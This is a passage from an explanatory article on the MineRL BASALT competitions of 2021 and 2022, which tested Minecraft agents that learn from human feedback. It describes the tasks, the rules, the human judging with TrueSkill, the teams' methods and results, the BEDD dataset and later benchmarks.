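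Their third hope concerned value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue people's goals rather than a faulty version of them. Some researchers argue that a powerful enough agent with the wrong objective could cause an existential catastrophe, and the authors saw learning objectives from people as a natural way to address this risk. They acknowledged that the same techniques could train a model to produce hate speech, but expected the good to outweigh the harm.

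Results on four Minecraft tasks can't confirm such large hopes. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *BASALT*, the organisers' post about the benchmark, one reader objected that writing a reward for a single task is a very different problem from writing one for a general AI system. In the same discussion, an organiser claimed only that better algorithms would help AI systems do what their designers intend, without solving the whole problem.

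### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reprints the instructions that entrants saw in 2022. The tasks were nearly the same as in 2021.

| Task | Start | What the agent must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | Find a cave without digging down, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains, with a water bucket and tools | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
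| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Village, with fences, gates and animal food | Build a pen beside a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Village, with building materials | Build a house in the village's style, then give a short tour of it | 12 minutes |

The agent ended an episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing Escape in 2022. Minecraft has no camera, so in MakeWaterfall the agent's view when the episode ended counted as its picture of the waterfall.

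FindCave is the easiest of the four tasks to score with a program. A program with full access to the game's data could use a few rules to check that the agent is underground in a natural space and hasn't dug its way in. Scoring from the screen image is harder, but still possible to some extent. KAIROS, the winning team of 2021, trained a network on about 82,000 images that people had labelled, and had its agent throw the snowball whenever the network was confident that the agent was in a cave.

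A program could also check that the agent in MakeWaterfall had poured water from a height. It would need to know who had poured it, because a rule that looked only for a waterfall in the final picture would reward natural ones. The organisers' own behavioural cloning agent in effect confused the two, learning to go near waterfalls but seldom making any. It is much harder to code a check for "beautiful" or "scenic". The 2022 winner, GoUp, made waterfalls almost as often as human players, but Milani and colleagues reported in the BEDD paper that the judges found it much weaker at choosing a good place and taking a good picture. A reward for making a waterfall would have measured little of that difference.

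Code could check much of the animal pen task, including whether the fence is closed and has a gate, and whether the animals inside are all of one kind. But the agent must also not harm the village, and the instructions only give examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging farms or attacking villagers. A program could check for each of these and still miss something a person would object to.

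BuildVillageHouse leaves the most to judgement. Unlike Build Battle, it has no blueprint. According to the instructions, the house need not be an exact copy, and the organisers are "more interested in having slight deviations" within the same style. An agent could satisfy a rule that counted the right materials by piling them in a heap, and a rule that required a match with an existing house would penalise the variation the organisers wanted.

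### A missing reward and an impossible one

In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues call these tasks "reward-free", meaning only that each task comes with a description in words and no reward function, even if someone could write one. Shah wanted tasks for which nobody could. He reasoned that if a program could score the agents, anybody could turn that program into a reward function, so people had to do the judging.

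Shah himself pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Because entrants weren't allowed to use the game's hidden data, the organisers could have scored agents from it without giving anyone a usable reward. They considered such tasks but liked them less. FindCave could probably have been scored this way, so its lack of a reward was partly the organisers' choice. Hidden data would have helped much less with scoring the scenic picture and the village style.

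Rough measures exist for all four tasks. Milani and colleagues counted people's movement-key presses as a proxy for distance travelled, and their right mouse clicks as a proxy for blocks placed. Building a house took around 180 right clicks. An agent that places no blocks has not built a house, so the counts are useful for spotting failure. They would work badly as rewards because an agent could stand still and click, and Milani and colleagues warn against training on them for this reason.

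### How the rules differed from Diamond's

The proposal compares BASALT with Diamond on four points. The comparison applies to Diamond's main track rather than the 2021 intro track, which also allowed hand-written behaviour.

| | Diamond | BASALT |
|---|---|---|
| What entrants had to economise | Practice in the game | Human feedback |
| Reward | Supplied for every task | None supplied |
| Methods | Restricted, to keep out knowledge of Minecraft | Any, without hidden game data |
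| Human data | The supplied recordings only | Any feedback that people who know Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes' instruction |

The two contests also used demonstrations for different purposes. In Diamond, demonstrations helped an agent earn a known reward with less practice. In BASALT, they were meant to "replace" the reward, according to Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. The organisers supplied 40 to 80 demonstrations per task in 2021, and entrants could ignore them or collect other kinds of feedback.

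BASALT limited training for all four tasks together to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, according to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. These limits kept the cost of rerunning an entry reasonable and stopped the richest team from winning just by using more resources.

Diamond's organisers banned hand-written behaviour because they wanted to know what an agent could learn, but BASALT's organisers allowed it because designers of real systems know the task in advance and can use whatever works. Entrants could even try to write a reward function, which the organisers had no need to forbid if they were right that it is hard. The organisers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks that seemed too easy to solve with hand-written rules. In the discussion of *BASALT*, one organiser predicted that such rules would not suffice for the remaining tasks without a great deal of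 effort. A critic doubted this and thought that, with massive work, one could solve MakeWaterfall without machine learning.

The results partly supported both sides. The winning teams in both years relied partly on scripts. GoUp, for example, wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. Both teams also needed trained networks to move around or recognise things, and neither came near human performance.

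The open rules also made the competition easier to run. The Diamond competition's committee had spent many hours checking code for forbidden tricks, while Shah and colleagues received almost no questions from entrants about what BASALT allowed.

The only firm restriction on methods was a ban on data from inside the simulator. Minecraft keeps an exact record of every block, which a program could use to look up the distance to the nearest tree or the contents of a hillside. No such record exists for the physical world, so the organisers applied the ban to training as well as the final test. For instance, an entrant couldn't train a tree detector on labelled pictures generated by the game engine, but could pay people to label pictures. The ban also made rewards harder to write, because they had to be based on what the agent could see.

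The rules allowed competitors to use general knowledge of the game, but not to read the agent's position out of the simulator. KAIROS instead estimated its agent's position from the agent's own actions and Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.317 metres per second, or roughly 22 centimetres per frame at 20 frames a second.

The organisers enforced the ban by inspecting and rerunning the top entries' code. One organiser admitted that it would be hard to catch an entrant who used hidden data to choose a method's settings and then submitted only the settings, but thought cheating this way would be more trouble than it was worth.

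### Simulated comparisons

Asking people which of two recordings they prefer is slow and expensive, and a programmer may need thousands of answers just to find out whether the code works. Diamond's environments were useful here. They came with the same software and had rewards, so a program could stand in for the person. Shah and colleagues suggested doing this on TreeChop, the wood-chopping task, with a formula known as the Boltzmann rational model:

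$$P = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rewards an agent earned in two recordings, and *P* is the probability that the simulated person prefers the first. β sets how reliable the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the recording with more reward.

Suppose one agent collects 3 units of wood, another collects 1, and β is 1. Then *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*¹ about 2.7, so the simulated person prefers the first with probability 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88, and makes the wrong choice about one time in eight. The programmer draws an answer with these probabilities for each pair of recordings, trains the agent on the answers alone, and checks whether it chops more wood.

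The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the simulated person prefers 63 units to 61 exactly as often as 3 to 1, though a real viewer would hardly notice the first difference. Scaling up the rewards widens the differences, so the simulated person makes fewer mistakes. In ObtainDiamond, making a stone pickaxe adds 32 points, and with β at 1 the simulated person would practically never make a mistake about it.

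Artificial answers can also lack the information an agent needs. NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, ran short of time and generated its comparisons by rule, ranking human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The team's network learned to predict the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its predictions did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. It suspected that the comparisons contained too little information about the task.

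### Organisers and funders

Shah led the first contest. He had done his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and had since moved to DeepMind. According to the proposal, he came up with the contest because he was frustrated by the lack of good benchmarks for algorithms that learn from preferences. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists seven members who helped organise it: Shah, Cody Wild, Steven Wang, Neel Alex, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the centre's director, Stuart Russell. The other six organisers were William Guss, Brandon Houghton, Nicholay Topin, Stephanie Milani, Anssi Kanervisto and AIcrowd's head, Sharada Mohanty. Katja Hofmann of Project Malmo was an adviser.

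Six of the thirteen (Shah, Wang, Houghton, Milani, Kanervisto and Mohanty) were among the presenters of the 2022 contest, along with Byron Galbraith and Karolis Ramanauskas, according to the listing for Galbraith, Kanervisto and colleagues' *Fifteen-minute Competition Overview Video*. This second contest focused more on adapting a model that had already learned to play Minecraft, but its NeurIPS abstract, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, repeats the hopes for regulation and alignment.

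Microsoft and AI Journal funded BASALT in both 2021 and 2022. OpenAI, Google and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also funded it in 2021. In 2022 the other funders were Encultured AI and the FTX Future Fund, which gave through a programme that let other people choose its grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, helped organise the competition.

BASALT and Diamond ran side by side in 2021 and shared a website, a Discord server for entrants, publicity, and AIcrowd's system for submitting agents. BASALT's organisers also recorded their demonstrations with the system that the Carnegie Mellon team had built for Diamond. Entrants didn't have to buy Minecraft, because Microsoft supplied a special version through Project Malmo.

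## Human judges instead of a score: the method and the results of 2021 and 2022

BASALT's tasks have no reward function, so the organisers had to rely on people to rank the entries. The judges compared agents instead of scoring each one, because it is hard to score an agent that builds half a fence but fairly easy to say whether it did better than another agent.

### From pairs of videos to a final score

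The judging had five steps:

1. The organisers ran each agent in a fixed set of test worlds and recorded its attempts on video.
2. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point, and picked the better one or called a draw.
3. TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, converted all the choices on a task into a rating for each agent.
4. The organisers normalised the ratings so that they could combine the four tasks.
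5. They averaged each agent's four normalised ratings.

TrueSkill describes an agent's skill with an estimate and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, with larger changes for new agents than for those with many results. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the chess rating system, partly because Elo gives no measure of uncertainty. The organisers also used the uncertainty to show next the pair of agents whose result would be most informative.

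For the fourth step they used this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here *x* is an agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. Shah and colleagues originally proposed dividing by σ alone, which would have given every task equal weight but could have exaggerated small differences between agents. For example, if three agents behave almost identically and get ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1, the standard deviation is about 0.08, and dividing by it gives scores of −1.2, 0 and 1.2. With a minimum divisor of 1, the scores are −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

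### 2021: three different methods, almost level

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. These are the scores of the top three and of the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline, from the retrospective by Shah and colleagues:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
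| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its results on the waterfall task; on the other three tasks together it was about average. A hand-written controller switched its agent between subtasks. One network sorted each screen image into one of twelve classes, such as cave, mountain or water, and another had learned from the demonstrations how to walk to a suitable place. Most of the rest was also hand-written.

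The obsidian team hand-coded almost nothing and used the same method for all four tasks. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, estimates the long-term value of each action from human demonstrations and the agent's own practice, without being given a reward. The network also had a memory, which let the agent stay beside a waterfall after making one. The memory also let it swim, which requires pressing the same key many times in a row.

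NotYourRL had the best animal pens, with an agent trained by imitation. The reward model it had built from automatic comparisons had not helped.

None of the top three teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. The first contest on learning from human feedback therefore tested learning from demonstrations and labelled pictures, but hardly any learning from comparisons or corrections.

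The order of the top three is uncertain. TrueSkill's standard deviation for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the average is uncertain by up to about 0.35, while only 0.12 separates first place from third. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have produced a different order. The gap between third place and fourth, which scored 0.05, was much larger.

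The floor in the formula also affected who won. It applied to three of the four tasks, where the ratings had a standard deviation below 1, so MakeWaterfall, where the agents differed most, counted for more than the others. Dividing the published scores by each task's own standard deviation, as originally planned, would put obsidian first with about 1.3 and KAIROS fourth with about 0.5. The floor was clearly right for the house task, because all the agents were within 0.3 of each other, well inside the margin of error, but less clearly right for caves and pens, where the judges did see differences. Both rules are defensible, which is another reason not to read much into KAIROS's narrow win.

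### VPT, the starting point for 2022

In 2022, entrants could start from a model that already knew how to play. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, described how OpenAI had trained it. The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed, so nobody can use them directly for behavioural cloning. The researchers got around this in four steps:

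1. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of play, including every key press and mouse movement.
2. The researchers trained a network on these recordings to work out the player's action from the frames before and after it. On recordings it had not seen, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web, kept the 70,000 or so that showed ordinary play without logos or other overlays, and had the network fill in the missing actions.
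4. They trained a second network on the result by behavioural cloning. This network sees only past frames and predicts what the player will do next.

The method works because the second step is much easier than the fourth. Someone who sees a player standing on the ground and then in the air can tell that the player jumped, but predicting the jump requires some idea of what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that the network in step 2 needed roughly a hundredth of the data that behavioural cloning did.

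The resulting model could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it still played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour while the paid players made 5.44. Further training with RL, which rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, improved it a great deal. According to the 2022 retrospective by Milani and colleagues, one version of VPT obtains a diamond in 20% of episodes.

BASALT supplied no such rewards, so the organisers made their baseline by training VPT further to imitate new human demonstrations of each task. The baseline could move around the Minecraft world but had trouble with tasks that have several stages. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the contest, says the baseline failed to carry out long plans when making waterfalls, pens and houses because its memory was short.

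### 2022: scripts win again

The organisers also recorded two experienced human players and an agent that pressed keys at random, and had the judges compare them with the entries.

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | KAIROS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.35 | −1.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −0.32 | −1.29 |
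| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.41 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.36 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −1.35 |

GoUp, a team from the games company NetEase, noticed that all four tasks follow the same steps: walk around, find the right place or object, then do something there. The team used a version of VPT for the walking and networks trained on about 26,000 labelled images to detect caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Once the networks had found the target, scripts took over. For instance, if the ground was too uneven for a house, a script dug or filled it, checked the picture again, and moved on to another site if that failed. GoUp's lead came mainly from waterfalls and houses, where scripts did the building. UniTeam beat GoUp at finding caves, which involves no building.

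UniTeam's agent searched the human demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation, as measured by VPT, and copied what the player did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 frames (about six seconds). *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a paper on the method, reports that the agent beat every other learning-based entry on three of the four tasks.

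In 2022, KAIROS took almost the opposite approach from 2021. People watched pairs of clips of the agent during training and chose the better video. The algorithm learned a reward from their choices and combined it with IQ-Learn, which obsidian had used in 2021. This was much closer to what the organisers had hoped for, but it scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline. KABasalt, which also set out to learn a reward from comparisons, scored −0.38.

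That is weak evidence against learning from comparisons. The difference from the baseline is only 0.04, and the retrospective reports no version of KAIROS's agent trained without the comparisons, so nobody can tell whether they helped or hurt. Both teams also had to fit a new and complicated training method into four days on one fairly old GPU. The scores do show that, under these limits, a team that wanted to win was better off writing scripts.

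Both years' winners combined engineering with human feedback. They relied on human demonstrations and on pictures that people had labelled, and the proposal counts both as feedback. The scripts handled the parts that a programmer could describe in advance. The organisers had hoped that averaging over four tasks would discourage such scripting, but four were few enough for a team to write separate scripts for each, such as GoUp's wall-building routine, which would be no use on a task without walls.

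Milani and colleagues discuss this as a general problem with competitions, in which entrants can usually place high without doing what the organisers intended. Diamond had used strict rules to address it, while BASALT gave separate prizes for research. In 2022, each of five advisers read about the methods, watched the agents and awarded $1,000 to one team. Two advisers chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. These prizes were small next to the $7,000 for first place, but two of the three teams that received them had finished below the baseline. For future contests the organisers recommended a wider choice of baselines, so that teams who want to try human feedback have working code to start from.

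AIcrowd had also announced a far larger prize from the sponsors, $100,000 for any agent that matched people on at least three tasks, meaning that judges preferred its videos to human ones at least half the time. No entry came close to meeting that standard.

### What human judging cost

Shah and colleagues had expected to pay about $100 per submission. In 2022, the organisers spent $14,849 on 3,049 usable comparisons of 17 agents, or nearly $900 per agent. The cost was higher partly because the organisers paid $3.75 for each comparison, expecting it to take 15 minutes, when the judges needed about five.

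Judging also took a long time. In 2021, the organisers announced the winners only about a week before the conference workshop, and they advised others to allow three months. They could not carry out full judging during the contest, so entrants got poor information about how they were doing. The 2021 public leaderboard relied on volunteers and on entrants comparing each other's agents, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. For 2022, under the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, an organiser watched one recording per task and graded it from 1 (random) to 5 (human level).

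Many comparisons yielded no information because the judges called a draw. This happened 80% of the time in 2021. In 2022, the figure was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for pens and houses. The agents may have become easier to tell apart, but the judging also changed. A small group of contractors did it in 2021. In 2022, the organisers used 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and write at least 100 characters explaining each choice. The organisers threw out 417 answers that looked careless. The 2022 videos also included two skilled people and an agent that pressed random keys. None of these appear in the 2021 ranking, and judges will rarely call a draw between a person and a random agent.

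TrueSkill ratings are only meaningful within the group that the judges compared. GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 doesn't show that it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 in 2021, because the two teams faced different opponents. The scores therefore can't confirm Milani and colleagues' statement that performance improved in 2022, though it may well be true, given that all the agents could now find their way around.

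### Fewer entrants, and the return of a rewarded task

In 2021, BASALT attracted 271 submissions from about 300 registered participants, while Diamond had 1,190 from about 450. Only about five BASALT teams did something other than modify the baseline. Shah and colleagues suspected four causes. The submission system was awkward, especially with four separate tasks. Without a reward, entrants could hardly tell whether a change to their agent had helped. They couldn't tell from the public leaderboard either. And even FindCave, the "easy" task, was too hard for quick experiments.

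Two of the four follow directly from removing the reward, so the contest's main idea partly explains the low numbers. It is unclear how much, because Diamond was in its third year and had just added a track for beginners, which would have brought in entries anyway.

For 2022 the organisers added an introductory track with a reward function. The agent had to obtain a diamond and make a shovel from it. It earned points for items along the way, much as in Diamond, and another 2,048 for the shovel. Its final score was its best from 20 episodes. The organisers intended the track to teach newcomers the software, and it was fairly easy to do well because a model that finds a diamond in 20% of episodes has about a 99% chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts. Submissions to BASALT rose to 504, and the number of teams rose from 37 to 63. The organisers attributed part of the increase to the new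 track. They thought most of the newcomers were less experienced, because the number of teams with competitive entries had barely changed.

The diamond shovel also became the fifth task in BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which Milani and colleagues released in 2023. Researchers can use this task to check within hours, without paying anyone, whether a training program works. It doesn't test whether an agent will choose a pretty spot for a waterfall, so BEDD still requires human judges for the final result on the other four tasks.

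BEDD makes that judging cheaper because it contains the videos and all 3,049 comparisons from 2022. A researcher with a new agent only has to pay for comparisons between that agent and the old ones. BEDD also gives later work a fixed group of opponents, which the two contests lacked. The judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player looked more human or which house better matched the village, and their answers help show where an agent falls short. For example, GoUp's agent searched sensibly for caves but often failed to find one, which suggests that its cave detector was the weak part. For training, BEDD has nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks. They total 361 hours, much less than the "over 600h" reported in the 2022 retrospective.

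### The BASALT tasks since 2022

Neither competition seems to have run again. The Diamond competition ended in 2021, apart from the shovel track. Researchers who use the BASALT tasks still compare their agents with the 2022 entries.

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, did so with a system called Mirror. Its video model, trained on about 2,900 hours of recorded play and then on videos of people doing the BASALT tasks, generates the next second or two of video as a person might play it. Another network predicts which actions would produce that video, carries them out in the game, and learns from what happens. Mirror can learn the link between video and actions from five hours of its own play, whereas VPT needed recordings from paid players.

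Ryu and colleagues replaced the human judges with fixed criteria. A waterfall counts if the agent has poured the water and is facing it at the end. They ran several of the 2022 entries again in the 11 test worlds for each task:

| | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, own play only | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
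| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror improved a lot on caves. On waterfalls, the difference between 36% and 45% is only one world (4 out of 11 versus 5), so the two versions and GoUp performed about equally well. No learned agent has yet successfully built a pen or a house.

By these criteria, GoUp builds houses almost as reliably as people do, but in 2022 the judges gave its houses 1.11 and the human players' houses about 2.3. Without judges, the test no longer measures whether a house is beautiful or in the style of the village, but anyone can repeat it, and the percentages are comparable from year to year.

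An AI model could in principle judge such qualities more cheaply than people, which the BEDD paper had called for. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of criteria and one frame in every 30 from videos of Minecraft play. They report 91.5% agreement with experienced players, at about an eighth of the cost. That figure is an average over six aspects of play, including efficiency and creativity. Agreement was 84% on task progress, the aspect closest to BASALT's main question. The average also covers only the 236 pairs in which the human judges had a clear favourite, so it doesn't measure agreement on close calls, and more than a quarter of BASALT's comparisons in 2022 were draws. People don't fully agree with each other either. When they scored single videos for creativity, the correlation between two people was 0.69, compared with 0.63 between GPT-4o and people.

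A test outside Minecraft gives more reason for caution. *SWE-Game* (2026) had AI models write video games and compared two ways of finding faults in them. Checks written in code reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on good and faulty cases), while an AI model watching video reached 78%.

Several Minecraft benchmarks from 2026 have returned to scoring agents with code. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses the agent's position to check whether it has visited the right places in the right order. *MineExplorer* (2026) checks for milestones, partly to keep the biases of AI models out of the results. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 tasks with exact conditions for success. One is to build a shelter, which passes if the blocks and lighting around the agent satisfy a rule.
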